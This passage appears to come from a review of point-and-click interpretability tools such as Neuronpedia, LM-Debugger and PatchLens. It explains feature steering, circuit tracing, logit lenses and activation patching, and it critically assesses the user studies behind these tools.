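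Even with a server, the developers cut each image into only nine patches, because they wanted to display every attention weight. Nine patches and one summary token give a 10 × 10 grid, whereas a standard model with 196 patches would need a 197 × 197 grid, or nearly 39,000 numbers for each head. The small model may recognise a dog but get the breed wrong, and its attention may behave differently from that of a full-size model. Hernandez and colleagues tested the tool on six computer science students, who found it very easy to use, although one couldn't tell which parts were clickable. Five of the six already knew about transformers, so the test provides little evidence about beginners.

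### A local program with a graphical front end

The remaining arrangement is a program that users install on their own computer. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Debugger*, offered one of the earliest ways to change a language model's internals by clicking. Their program breaks down what a feed-forward step adds to the residual stream:

fₗ = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ

Each vᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the model learned in training, and mᵢ is how strongly the current text activates it. Passing vᵢ through the model's output step, as in the logit lens, gives the tokens it promotes. The user can search for vectors that promote a concept and switch them on or off. Switching a vector off sets its mᵢ to zero, and switching it on sets its mᵢ to that of the most strongly activated vector in the layer.

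Given "My wife is working as a", GPT-2 ranked "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress" highest. After the researchers searched for words related to software and switched on two of the vectors they found, the top predictions became "software" and "programmer". They chose the prompt and the vectors themselves, so a user's first attempt may not work as well.

In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tested their program on much larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters. The program starts from a prediction and works backwards through the model, keeping only the connections that contributed most. Users can type their own sentence, adjust how many connections to keep, and click on any point to see its logit lens reading, but they can't change anything inside the model. The method estimates importance without patching, which Tufanov and colleagues say makes it about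 100 times faster than typical patching methods.

Neither LM-Debugger nor the LM Transparency Tool is entirely code-free. LM-Debugger needs a web server and a search index, and the LM Transparency Tool starts from a typed command and a settings file. Both teams also hosted online demos that need no installation. *InterpLens*, a more recent program, saves memory by attaching to a loaded model, but the user has to load that model first. Hardware is the other obstacle, since a 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 60 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has.

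### Model size against user control

| Where the model runs | Examples | Largest model | Own prompts? | Own changes to internals? | Who pays for computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the browser | Transformer Explainer | 124 million parameters | Yes | No | The user, through their own device |
| Nowhere, because the results are stored | AnimatedLLM, Patchscopes article | Whatever the designers can run once | No | No | The designers, once |
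| On a shared server | Workbench, PatchLens | 405 billion parameters | Yes | Yes, in PatchLens | Mostly public grants |
| On the user's computer | LM-Debugger, LM Transparency Tool | 1.5 billion for LM-Debugger's GPT-2 models, 30 billion for the LM Transparency Tool | Yes | Yes, in LM-Debugger | The user |

Lincroft and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the size of the model and the learner's control over it. They knew of no earlier learning tool that ran a research-scale model live on the learner's own input, and they attribute this to browser limits. Workbench is arguably an exception, since it was already public in October 2025 and students type their own examples into it. The trade-off also explains control over interventions less well than control over prompts. LM-Debugger let people change the internals of a small model in 2022, while the LM Transparency Tool only lets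 them inspect a much larger one. The designers' aims therefore mattered as well as the hardware.

A shared server comes closest to avoiding the trade-off, but it is also the hardest to keep running. Anyone can copy AnimatedLLM's files to an ordinary web server and leave them there for years. NDIF needs staff, processors and new grants, and every interface built on it stops working if the service does. ViT-Explainer also depends on a server, and its source code was not yet public when the tool was described in April 2026, so nobody else could have taken it over.

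## What can someone do on Neuronpedia without writing code?

Visitors to Neuronpedia can look up features, steer a model and trace a circuit for free, without installing anything. It is probably the most widely used public platform for interpretability. It depends on servers, but it could remain available if its team stopped running it, because since March 2025 anyone has been able to copy its code and data and host their own version.

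### From a game to a research platform

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, the individual units in its feed-forward layers. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls trying to collect descriptions of these neurons from the public, an experiment that grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. This suggests that members of the public could do useful work, but it doesn't establish that the players understood the neurons better than GPT-4 did, because language models did the scoring.

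Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question. The researcher Joseph Bloom then directed the site's shift to hosting data and tools for interpretability researchers. The code was released a year later, with more than four terabytes of data on 11 models. Lin promised tools "for absolutely everyone" in the announcement, but Neuronpedia's *Introduction* now describes the purpose as speeding up researchers' work by handling visualisation, sharing and hosting.

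The game relied on the public for the explanations it collected, and it gave each player a small task and a score. The research platform is also open to the public but doesn't depend on their contributions. Its tools are much more powerful than the game's, but users have to bring their own question, which the philosophers in the logit lens workshop found hard. Some help is available, including a page of key concepts, saved steering demos and a two-part video series called "Attribution Graphs for Dummies".

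### Reading a feature's page

Every feature on the site has its own page. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains the page for a GPT-2 Small layer 6 feature that responds to measurements, and acknowledges that the page "can seem a little overwhelming at first".

Most of the page shows top examples, the passages where the feature was most active, with the relevant tokens highlighted. To find them, someone runs the model over a large sample of text and records how strongly the feature activates on each token. For one Llama-3.1-8B feature on Neuronpedia, the sample was 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. Looking only at the strongest activations can make a feature seem more consistent than it is.

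The page also lists the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. As in LM-Debugger, these come from passing the feature's direction through the model's output step. They show how the feature affects the model's prediction of the next word, while the top examples show what activates it.

At the top of the page is a short label, usually written by a language model that has seen the top examples. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has two labels on Neuronpedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash called it "lens", while o4-mini described it as responding to technical terms for camera equipment. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a labelling method that also uses the tokens a feature promotes. It changed one feature's label from a mixture of locations, political words and code to "cities". Visitors can vote on labels, request new ones and write their own, and they should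 treat any label as a guess to check.

They can check it by typing their own text into the page, which then shows how strongly the feature responds to each token. Someone who doubts that the measurement feature is about measurement could compare "seven metres" with "seven o'clock" and "seven sisters". This experiment takes less than a minute and tests a prediction that can fail.

Visitors who don't have a particular feature in mind can search more than 50 million features. Searching by topic compares the query with the features' labels, so it may miss badly labelled ones. Entering a sentence runs it through the model and ranks features by how strongly they respond, regardless of their labels. Live tests like this need a running copy of the model, which Neuronpedia doesn't provide for everything it hosts. On the page for Julius Han's *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct*, for example, visitors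 have to ask the team to enable live tests.

### Steering a model

Neuronpedia's *Steering* explains how to steer a model. The user picks a model, searches for a feature by its label, sets the feature's strength with a slider and sends a message. Answers from the unchanged and steered models appear side by side, and the user can share the conversation as a link. The limit is 240 requests an hour, which is plenty for manual use.

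By default the site adds the feature's direction v to the activation h, multiplied by the chosen strength s:

h′ = h + s · v

A strength of 0 therefore changes nothing. Under another setting, "Orthogonal Decomp", the strength multiplies the part of the activation that already lies along v, so 1 changes nothing and 0 removes the feature's direction. Someone who switches methods without resetting the slider could easily misread the result. With the default method, a negative strength subtracts a fixed amount of the feature, even at tokens where it was inactive, although the instructions describe this as removing the feature.

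The two answers may also differ for reasons unrelated to the feature, because the model picks its words partly at random at any temperature above 0. Users can use the settings on the page to set the temperature to 0 or to repeat the comparison with several random seeds.

Some steering demos address questions that matter outside research. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) announced one built with Anthropic on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The demo limits how far the model's activations can drift from its usual assistant character. Visitors can try to talk both the ordinary and the limited version into giving harmful or flattering answers, an experiment that a policy worker could run and understand.

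### How circuit tracing works

Steering tests whether a feature can affect the output, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Circuit tracing is an attempt to reconstruct those steps. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version of the method, with a code library for researchers and a point-and-click version on Neuronpedia. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library works.

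A transformer's feed-forward steps are hard to trace because their neurons tend to respond to many unrelated concepts. The library therefore uses transcoders, small networks that read the input of a feed-forward step and predict its output from a few features:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the input, z lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the predicted output. The function f prevents negative values, and the W's and b's are numbers learned in training. The list z is often at least 32 times as long as h, but nearly all its entries are zero. A sparse autoencoder usually rebuilds its input activation. A transcoder predicts the result of a calculation, so it can replace that calculation. Per-layer transcoders each predict the output of one layer, while cross-layer transcoders also contribute to later layers. Cross-layer transcoders give simpler graphs but are harder to train.

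The library then runs the prompt and freezes two things at the values they took on that run, the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. With these fixed, a feature's input before f is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model:

uₜ = Σₛ cₛₜ + constant

The contribution cₛₜ is how much source s adds to target t. For a feature that acts on a later one directly through the residual stream, it is, apart from the frozen scaling,

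cₛₜ = zₛ (dₛ · eₜ)

where zₛ is the source's activity, dₛ is the direction it writes to the residual stream and eₜ is the direction the target reads from. A source matters a lot if it is very active and writes in the direction that the target reads. Other contributions travel through attention to later token positions.

One backward pass calculates how much every earlier source contributes to one target. Older methods switched off one active feature at a time, which took a separate run for each. The library repeats the backward pass for many features and for the most likely next tokens. It uses the top ten tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. The result is an attribution graph, where the nodes are features, prompt tokens and possible next tokens, and the lines between them show the contributions.

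A full graph is too dense to read, so the software prunes it. It estimates each node's influence on the answer, both direct and through other nodes, and keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total. By default, a packaged version of the *circuit-tracer* library keeps enough nodes to account for 80% of the influence among nodes, and enough lines to account for 98% among lines. Stricter settings make a graph easier to read but may hide a weaker route that also matters.

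The user does the rest of the interpretation. Clicking a node shows its top examples and strongest connections. The user can pin important nodes and combine those that seem to have the same function into a "supernode". In the Neuronpedia graph for the prompt below, a supernode called "Texas" contains six features at the token "Dallas", spread between layers 4 and 20. This grouping takes time and judgment, and researchers have started to automate it. The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* found the expected middle step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals.

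### From Dallas to Sacramento

Hanna and colleagues demonstrate the method with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model that answers "Austin" might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers loaded Google's 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B with cross-layer transcoders containing 2.5 million features. They computed the graph, labelled its features by hand and found a node for Texas between Dallas and Austin. They found a matching node for California when they used a similar prompt about Oakland.

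To test this reading, they returned to the Dallas prompt and multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4. They also set the California features to ten times their original value, limiting both changes to layers 16 to 21. The model's most likely next tokens changed as follows:

| Rank | Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austin | 44.1% | Sacramento | 30.3% |
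| 2 | not | 7.7% | San | 11.2% |
| 3 | the | 5.3% | Austin | 8.7% |
| 4 | Texas | 4.1% | not | 7.7% |
| 5 | Fort | 3.6% | the | 4.1% |

If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California. The result is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state on this prompt. However, multipliers of −4 and 10 push the features well outside their original values on these prompts. The test shows that the features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute at their normal strength. Pushing an unrelated feature equally hard would have been a useful control.

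A visitor to Neuronpedia can run much the same experiment by clicking. Lin (2025) describes the effects of steering each step negatively in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Weakening the "capital" supernode makes the model answer "Texas", the state rather than its capital. Weakening the "Texas" supernode gives "Albany", the capital of New York. The user can also search for a California feature that isn't in the graph, add it at a chosen position and turn up its strength, which changes the answer to "Sacramento". Lin calls such results "pretty strong evidence" for a guess about the circuit, though not proof, which seems fair for a single prompt.

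The website therefore covers the whole path from prompt to intervention, with fewer choices at each step:

| Step | On the website | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model | A few models from a menu | More models, and transcoders that users trained themselves |
| Compute the graph | Type a prompt and wait a few seconds | Also choose what to explain, such as the "Austin" logit minus the "Texas" logit |
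| Prune it | Adjust the settings | Adjust the settings |
| Label and group features | AI-written labels are already there, and users can save and share graphs | The same kind of interface, but without AI-written labels |
| Intervene | Steer features and supernodes, including features outside the graph | Set exact values, limit changes to chosen layers and choose how they spread |
| Repeat over many prompts | One graph at a time | Write a loop |

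Users would probably still need the library to reproduce the published probabilities, which depend on exact multipliers and a fixed range of layers, or to check whether the same route appears for all 50 states. The library can run on Gemma-2-2B in a free Colab notebook, so they would need to work with code but wouldn't need special hardware.

### What the graph leaves out

Transcoders copy feed-forward steps imperfectly, and the difference between a step's true output and the transcoder's prediction goes into an "error node", which has no interpretation. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that the method adds this difference back so the model's original output stays the same. A graph can therefore lead to the right answer even when its features explain little of it. Hanna and colleagues warn that important mechanisms may be missing when much of the influence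 comes from error nodes.

Neuronpedia offers a "replacement" score, roughly the share of influence between prompt and answer that passes through features rather than errors. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports an average of 0.53 for simplified graphs of two capital-city circuits. Even for this standard teaching example, a simplified graph may account for only about half of the influence.

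Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information about Texas moved from "Dallas" to the last token, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". This limitation matters most for tasks where the hard part is finding the right word, such as working out who "she" refers to.

Users may not notice these gaps. Anthropic's announcement described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps, but the fixed text on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page has no warning about errors or attention next to the graph. It consists of menus and controls, including buttons marked "Guide" and "Info". Anyone who goes straight from typing a prompt to reading the diagram would need to already know what an error node is.

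Neuronpedia has since added graphs with attention features for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced them in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, and they use a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Triangles mark the attention features, and clicking on one shows what made the model attend from one position to another. These graphs show more of how the model uses attention, but beginners have to learn another kind of node.

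### What the site offered in late 2026

By October 2026 Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of data and listed 40 models, up from 11 when its code was released. They ranged from Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, to Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and outsiders can download all of them. The site has also displayed Anthropic's own graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, but visitors can only read those graphs.

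The available tools vary a lot between models. Circuit tracing started with Gemma-2-2B and later expanded to Qwen3-4B and the Gemma 3 family. When Qwen3-4B was added in August 2025, prompts were limited to 64 tokens and users couldn't yet steer from its graphs, though Neuronpedia planned to fix both. Other tools cover more models. Visitors can browse 8.6 million neurons in 10 models and over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Another tool translates activations into plain English.

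The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, is probably the easiest of the new tools to start with. Like the tuned lens, it translates a state from the middle of the network before applying the model's output step. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, gives the formula:

JacobianLens(hₗ) = softmax(W · LayerNorm(Jₗ hₗ))

The matrix Jₗ records how a small change at layer l affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, averaged over many prompts. Replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Neuronpedia demonstrates the tool by asking Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" tops the lens's list of concepts inside the model. A visitor can then swap one concept for another and see whether the answer changes. This is easy to overdo in smaller models, where Neuronpedia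 advises changing fewer layers.

The new lens may improve on the logit lens more for some models than for others. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls it a straightforward upgrade, but notes that it shows which concepts are present, not how the model computes them. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes a failed attempt to replicate the published results on that model, even though two checks found no fault in the code. Neuronpedia provides ready-made lenses for 36 models, so a user can try the same question on several. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced an improved version, the J++ Lens, on 15 October.

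All of these tools now run on interp-engine, which Lin released in August (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026). Programmers can use it to read or change a model's activations at 34 standard points, which have the same names for every type of model. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes more than 40 times as much text per second as Transformers, the usual Python library. People who don't write code never see the engine, but Lin says its speed lets the site host larger models, accept longer texts and raise its request limits.

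### Who uses it, and what they have found

Neuronpedia has published few usage figures. Users generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs in roughly the first two weeks of circuit tracing on the site, up to mid-June 2025. That month, Lin also reported a record 100,000 requests a day to the site's programming interface, though most of those probably came from scripts. Neither figure shows how many people were involved or whether they were researchers.

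Outsiders have built on the site. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, took a technique from systems biology for finding small recurring patterns in networks and applied it to Neuronpedia's graphs. Zach Goldfine, who was still learning the field through ARENA's exercises, wrote software for repeating published experiments on other models and used it in a first attempt to reproduce an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts. Lin and colleagues especially want ideas from other fields, which they think automated research agents are least likely to come up with.

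But Kenney and Goldfine both wrote code, as did nearly everyone else whose community project the site has featured. A visitor can make a new observation by clicking and easily share it with a link. Turning it into a finding usually means repeating it on many prompts, and at that point most people switch to a notebook or the programming interface. The largest documented contribution that required no code is still the 10,000 explanations written by the game's players, who were given a ready-made task.

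## How does a patching experiment become a mouse gesture?

In PatchLens, users click on an activation to read it with the logit lens and drag it onto another prompt to patch it. Lincroft and colleagues presented the tool in November 2026, after watching 13 philosophy students struggle with a notebook. Along with this research method, PatchLens gives newcomers things to try. Neuronpedia's game also gave its players a task, but most people who open a research interface have to think of their own.

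### Five obstacles and five goals

Lincroft and colleagues identify five difficulties in giving interpretability techniques to people outside the field, and set a design goal for each.

| Difficulty | Design goal | What PatchLens does |
|---|---|---|
| Activations have no readable form, and the usual plots assume practice in reading them. | Show the residual stream as tokens, laid out by layer and position. | Users read, click and drag words in a grid. |
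| Running a technique is only one part of an experiment. | Put guided experiments before independent ones. | Set tasks supply the question, the prompts and the interpretation, with hints on request. |
| To a learner, a patch that changes nothing looks just like a bad prompt or a broken tool. | Make sure that early results can support a conclusion. | Task authors try out every supplied prompt in advance. |
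| A result doesn't come with its own limits. | Explain what a technique shows and what it doesn't, in the same place. | Each view has its own explanations, and a glossary is always available. |
| The model differs from the assistants people know. | Offer large models and correct people's expectations. | The menu goes up to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and opening slides explain the difference. |

The first goal draws on "seamful" design, the idea that designers should sometimes reveal the joins between a system's parts. A chat window hides one such join by presenting a reply as a finished block, although the model ran once for every token. In 2004 Matthew Chalmers and Areti Galani wrote that people who need to understand or change a hidden mechanism should see it in a form that is robust, simple and easy to manipulate. Lincroft and colleagues think the usual plots are neither robust nor simple.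 They chose tokens because learners can already read them, and can change an activation in the same place they read it.

### Words in a grid

PatchLens shows each prompt as a grid with one row per token and one column per layer. Each cell contains the logit lens's top-ranked token at that position and layer, with darker shading for higher probability. Arrows between cells trace the residual stream from layer to layer.

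The layout is much like that of the heatmap that had confused the philosophers, but the arrows and the response to a click are new. When a user clicks a cell, the software highlights its row and column, as a spreadsheet does, along with the earlier positions and layers that could have influenced it, a region the interface calls the "cone". It dims everything else, and a panel lists the ten highest-ranked tokens.

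On the Colosseum prompt in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, the user can click on layer 40 at "um", the last piece of "Colosseum". The ten tokens in the panel include "Rome", although the model is predicting what follows "Colosseum" at that position. They don't include the word it eventually predicts.

At this level of detail, a screen fits only 8 to 12 of this model's 80 layers. Users can collapse bands of layers or show only every nth layer. Showing every eighth layer fits the model into about ten columns but leaves out most of the places where a prediction might change.

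### Dragging the Eiffel Tower onto the Colosseum

In PatchLens, the Eiffel Tower patch takes five actions:

1. The user types the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and gets a grid that ends in "Paris".
2. The user types the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and gets a second grid that ends in "Rome".
3. The user clicks on layer 20 at "Tower". The panel ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.
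4. The user drags this cell onto layer 20 at "um" in the Colosseum grid.
5. A third grid appears below the other two, and its last cell now contains "Paris".

The third grid uses colour to show how far the change spread. The inserted cell is blue, like the source prompt. Cells that the patch couldn't reach are pink, and later cells whose values changed are purple. The change can spread only to higher layers and later tokens, so the row for "The" is entirely pink.

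The two swapped tokens, "Tower" and "um", are each the last token of a landmark's name, and so the first position where the model has seen the whole name. *Week 5*, the patching lesson from Northeastern University's Neural Mechanics course, describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Researchers added noise to the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", then restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones brought back "Seattle". The middle-layer activations at the last token of the name mattered most.

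The two landmarks also work well as a pair because both names are four tokens long, which puts "Tower" and "um" both at position 5. The Northeastern lesson recommends such matches, for example swapping "France" for "Germany" rather than for "The United States of America", because the longer name shifts everything after it. A beginner who picked two landmarks at random would often get names of different lengths without knowing that this mattered.

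### What the drag establishes

The drag shows that patching one state was enough to change the answer. The prompt has ten tokens and the model has 80 layers, so the user has tested one site out of 800.

Lincroft and colleagues warn that the information may also be elsewhere, and that the same site may not matter for other landmarks. The patch doesn't show that the site is necessary either. PatchLens has no gesture for testing necessity, because every patch copies a state from another prompt instead of disabling one.

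What a result means depends on where the user drops the cell. Dragging the state at "The" from one grid to the other will change nothing, because the model has processed only that word in both prompts and so computes the same state. Dragging the last cell of the last row will always produce "Paris", because the final state at the final token already determines the prediction. Neither result reveals anything new about the model, but both would make good exercises because a beginner can work out the answer before trying them.

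Lincroft and colleagues overstate one point when they write that the learner establishes that the output depended on the tokens in the dragged cell. The drag copies the whole activation, a list of 8,192 numbers in this model, and the ten tokens in the panel are only a partial reading of it. The top token was "France", yet the answer became "Paris". The activation may contain the city, or it may identify the landmark and leave later layers to look up the city. A user could investigate by ending both prompts with "is in the country of" and dragging the same cell. If "Italy" became "France", the activation would have to carry more than the name of a city. The words in the grid are a convenient way to select activations, but a learner could easily think that they had moved a word.

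### Why PatchLens uses the plain logit lens

PatchLens uses the original logit lens. The tuned lens, the Jacobian lens and Future Lens are later variants that aim to give more faithful readings, but they have to be "fitted", which means calculating extra parameters for each model before using them.

Lincroft and colleagues give two reasons for accepting the loss. The practical one is that the plain lens works immediately on any model that NDIF hosts. NDIF's selection changes, and a tool built on fitted lenses would need new ones each time. In a March 2026 talk, Sarti (2026), who builds interfaces for NDIF, said it planned to drop Llama-3.1-405B and was trying to host newer models, including Kimi and Qwen 3.5. (PatchLens still listed the Llama model in November.) Fitting lenses is less of a problem now that Neuronpedia has ready-made Jacobian lenses for many models, but a PatchLens user could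 still pick a model that nobody had fitted a lens for.

The other reason is that the plain lens is easier to teach. It applies the matrix that the model itself uses to produce its output, while a fitted lens adds a step that the designers would have to explain before anyone could read a cell. But the model applies that matrix only after layer 80, so using it after layer 20 isn't quite the model's own operation. With either lens, beginners have to learn that a cell approximates what is in the state.

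Fitted lenses also don't always beat the plain lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the plain lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. *I built a web tool to see and edit what an AI*, a hobbyist's report, found that the Jacobian lens helped on some model families and did nothing on others, regardless of size. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters gave better readings than a Pythia model with 2.8 billion. These two informal reports on small models provide little evidence about the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but they suggest that a designer can't assume a fitted lens will be worth the effort.

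The choice of lens also matters less for patching than for reading activations. Dragging a cell copies the activation itself, so the Colosseum prompt would end in "Paris" whichever lens labelled the cells. A poor lens can still lead users to drag the wrong cell or misunderstand why a patch worked.

### Tasks that work the first time

Instructors can create guided activities inside PatchLens without writing code. Each activity consists of short units. A unit sets a task, names the concept behind it and explains why the concept matters outside the tool. It also includes prompts to load and run, a check on the model's output, a box for notes and, at the end, a suggestion for the learner to try with their own prompt. Learners can move on without passing the check or writing notes.

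Lincroft and colleagues wrote an activity with nine units and 18 prompts for their later study of 61 people. One prompt is "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is". The model has never been told the colour, so its prediction is a guess, and learners see that it has only the prompt and its parameters to work from. This corrects an expectation people bring from assistants with a memory feature.

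Hints appear only when the learner asks for them. The first kind suggests what to look at, the next points to particular rows, columns or controls, and the last loads a working setup. For a patching unit, the author can specify both prompts and the exact layer and position, so someone who has never designed an experiment can run a good one and then change one thing at a time.

Activity designers test every prompt on the guided path beforehand to make sure it gives a result a learner can interpret. This spares beginners some baffling results, but it also makes the method look better than it is. Researchers run many patches that change nothing and use them to decide what to try next, but someone who does only the prepared tasks may conclude that patching usually works. Lincroft and colleagues also acknowledge that explanations tied to one concrete example may not transfer well to new cases.

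Their answer is to let people enter their own prompts at every step, not just at the end. That seems right for learning, but it brings back the problem the checks were meant to solve. A user who replaces the Colosseum with a landmark the model hasn't learned about will get a confusing result with no prepared explanation.

For such moments, PatchLens has three welcome slides on how the model differs from a chat assistant, walkthroughs of each part of the screen, and a reference sheet on what a cell contains. Lincroft and colleagues wanted the caveats next to the results because they expect people to overlook a warning given anywhere else. They admit that this version only partly achieves that. The third grid has no note explaining that "Paris" is evidence about a single site, or that the words in the cells are approximate. Adding one directly below the new answer would make the Colosseum example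 safer.

### Ten students try the first version

Lincroft and colleagues piloted the first complete version with ten philosophy graduate students who had little or no background in AI. The students were attending the same summer school that had hosted the notebook workshop in an earlier year. An instructor briefly introduced both techniques, and the students then had two hours with PatchLens and a guided worksheet.

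Nine of them filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. The mean was 51.9, well below the usual benchmark of 68, and individual scores ran from 32.5 to 75. Nine responses are too few for a precise rating, and Lincroft and colleagues used the results mainly to find problems. Still, the students had an instructor and a worksheet, which visitors who find the website on their own would not have.

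The students could manage the interface but couldn't find their way around it without outside guidance, and they asked for more detailed steps. The team made these changes:

- They moved the guidance into the application, as a walkthrough that introduces each control where it appears.
- They added a pop-up explanation to the control for skipping layers, and removed an orange fill that marked the final prediction, because students hadn't understood either.
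- They expanded the tutorial and linked explanations to each view, because several students had forgotten the difference between the logit lens and patching.
- They fixed a bug in how the software handled spaces at the end of a prompt. The spaces had produced misleading output, and two students lost confidence in the tool as a result.

The team also turned down two requests. Two students found the screen crowded. The team made the final prediction stand out more, because students had been overlooking it, but kept the grid dense so that people could see a prediction develop across many layers at once. The same complaint came up in the later study, where the revised tool still scored below the benchmark. Showing only one row and a few layers at first, with the full grid available on request, might have satisfied both sides.

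The other request was for patching several places at once. Lincroft and colleagues refused because a single patch is easier to understand. If changing one cell changes the answer, the learner knows which cell was responsible. But a model can spread information over several tokens. Copying any one of the four tokens in "Eiffel Tower" might then do nothing, even if copying all four would change the answer, and a learner limited to single patches could wrongly conclude that the information wasn't there. The restriction makes sense for a first lesson, but it prevents learners from testing whether several tokens carry the information together.

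### NDIF Workbench and the claim to be first

Lincroft and colleagues describe PatchLens as the first browser-based tool that lets non-experts use the logit lens and activation patching on research-scale models. They don't discuss Workbench, NDIF's own code-free interface, which was already in public beta 13 months earlier. They probably knew of it, since NDIF lists three of the five authors, Jonathan Bell, Emma Bortz and Adam Belfki, as team members.

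Workbench first had only the logit lens. By March 2026 it also had patching, and Sarti described using it on Llama-3.1-405B by dragging and dropping arrows. For a simple experiment, such as patching at each layer, he would rather start there than write code, because he can quickly change the prompt and try again. Workbench therefore came first on the technical part of the claim by about eight months, with the same two techniques, a very similar gesture and an equally large model.

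On its code-hosting page, NDIF describes Workbench as an interface for exploratory analysis of open models, and the poster abstract *NDIF* presents it as a research platform for rapid exploration and for teaching about AI. When the beta opened, NDIF shared a post welcoming the prospect of access to model internals for experts in other domains. Sarti also expects the users to be mostly researchers and educators, including some researchers from outside machine learning who want to try out ideas in their own field. A historian or linguist with no machine learning training would count as a non-expert by Lincroft and colleagues' definition, so the researcher and non-expert audiences overlap.

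Workbench and PatchLens differ more in how much help a newcomer gets. In the Northeastern course, the instructions for Workbench were on a separate course page, and a teacher was in the room. PatchLens has tasks, hints and explanations built in, so people can use it without an instructor. It would be more accurate to say that PatchLens was the first to build guided lessons around patching on large models for people who may never have written code or designed an experiment.

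Sarti mentioned a small study in the Northeastern University class that compared Workbench with nnterp, a Python library that produces the same plots in a notebook. Students generally found the plots intuitive in both. This is encouraging for people who want to start by clicking and move to code later, but the course required Python and PyTorch, so the study can't show how Workbench would suit people who don't program.

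## Do interactive tools teach people how language models work?

Three research teams have randomly assigned members of the public to an interactive tool or an alternative and then tested what they knew. In the clearest result, from Cho and colleagues, people who used Transformer Explainer did better on a short quiz than people who read a blog post or watched a video. Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer and couldn't establish which taught more. In the third experiment, scores on questions about language models fell even among people who had received no teaching, which suggests a problem with the questions.

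All three teams recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and tested them in the same session. Two teams accepted only people who said they were interested in how generative AI works. These participants probably resemble the curious visitors the tools are meant for more closely than philosophy graduate students do, but they were paid and had no question of their own to answer.

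### Transformer Explainer against a blog post and a video

In an earlier study by Cho and colleagues, 74% of the 145 participants preferred the tool to a blog post. Participants also rated it higher for enjoyment, overall experience and how likely they were to use it again. People can enjoy a tool without learning much from it, so the researchers followed up with an experiment that included a quiz.

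This experiment used the version with the step-by-step guide. The researchers recruited people who had at most heard of generative AI without understanding it, and the final analysis included 90 of them in three groups of 30. One group used Transformer Explainer, another read a popular post about GPT-2 by Jay Alammar, and the third watched videos from the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown. The researchers cut irrelevant material from the post and the videos so that each resource took about 30 minutes. Participants had up to 45 minutes.

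Participants answered the quiz's seven multiple-choice questions without looking back at the material. The questions covered how a transformer generates text, its overall structure, how it turns text into numbers, attention (two questions), the feed-forward step, and the settings that affect the choice of the next word. Tool users got 73.3% of the answers right, or about five out of seven, and scored higher than both other groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). Cho and colleagues show the other groups' averages in a chart but don't state them in the text, which makes the size of the difference harder to judge.

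The tests were one-sided, meaning they measured only evidence that the tool was better. A two-sided test, which also allows for the tool being worse, would roughly double the p-values to 0.042, still under the usual threshold of 0.05. Some secondary results would no longer meet that threshold. Tool users reported less mental effort than blog readers (p = 0.044) and more confidence in explaining the basics than video watchers (p = 0.047), but both p-values would rise to about 0.09.

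A bigger concern is that the researchers excluded 38 of the 128 people who started, or 30%. To stay in, participants had to answer at least two of three simple questions about their material, spend more than five minutes on it, and not rush through the quiz. It makes sense to remove people who took the fee without doing the reading, but each group got different questions, such as one about the range of the tool's temperature slider. If one group's questions were harder, that group would have lost more of its less attentive members, which would have raised its average. Cho and colleagues don't say how many of the 38 came from each group.

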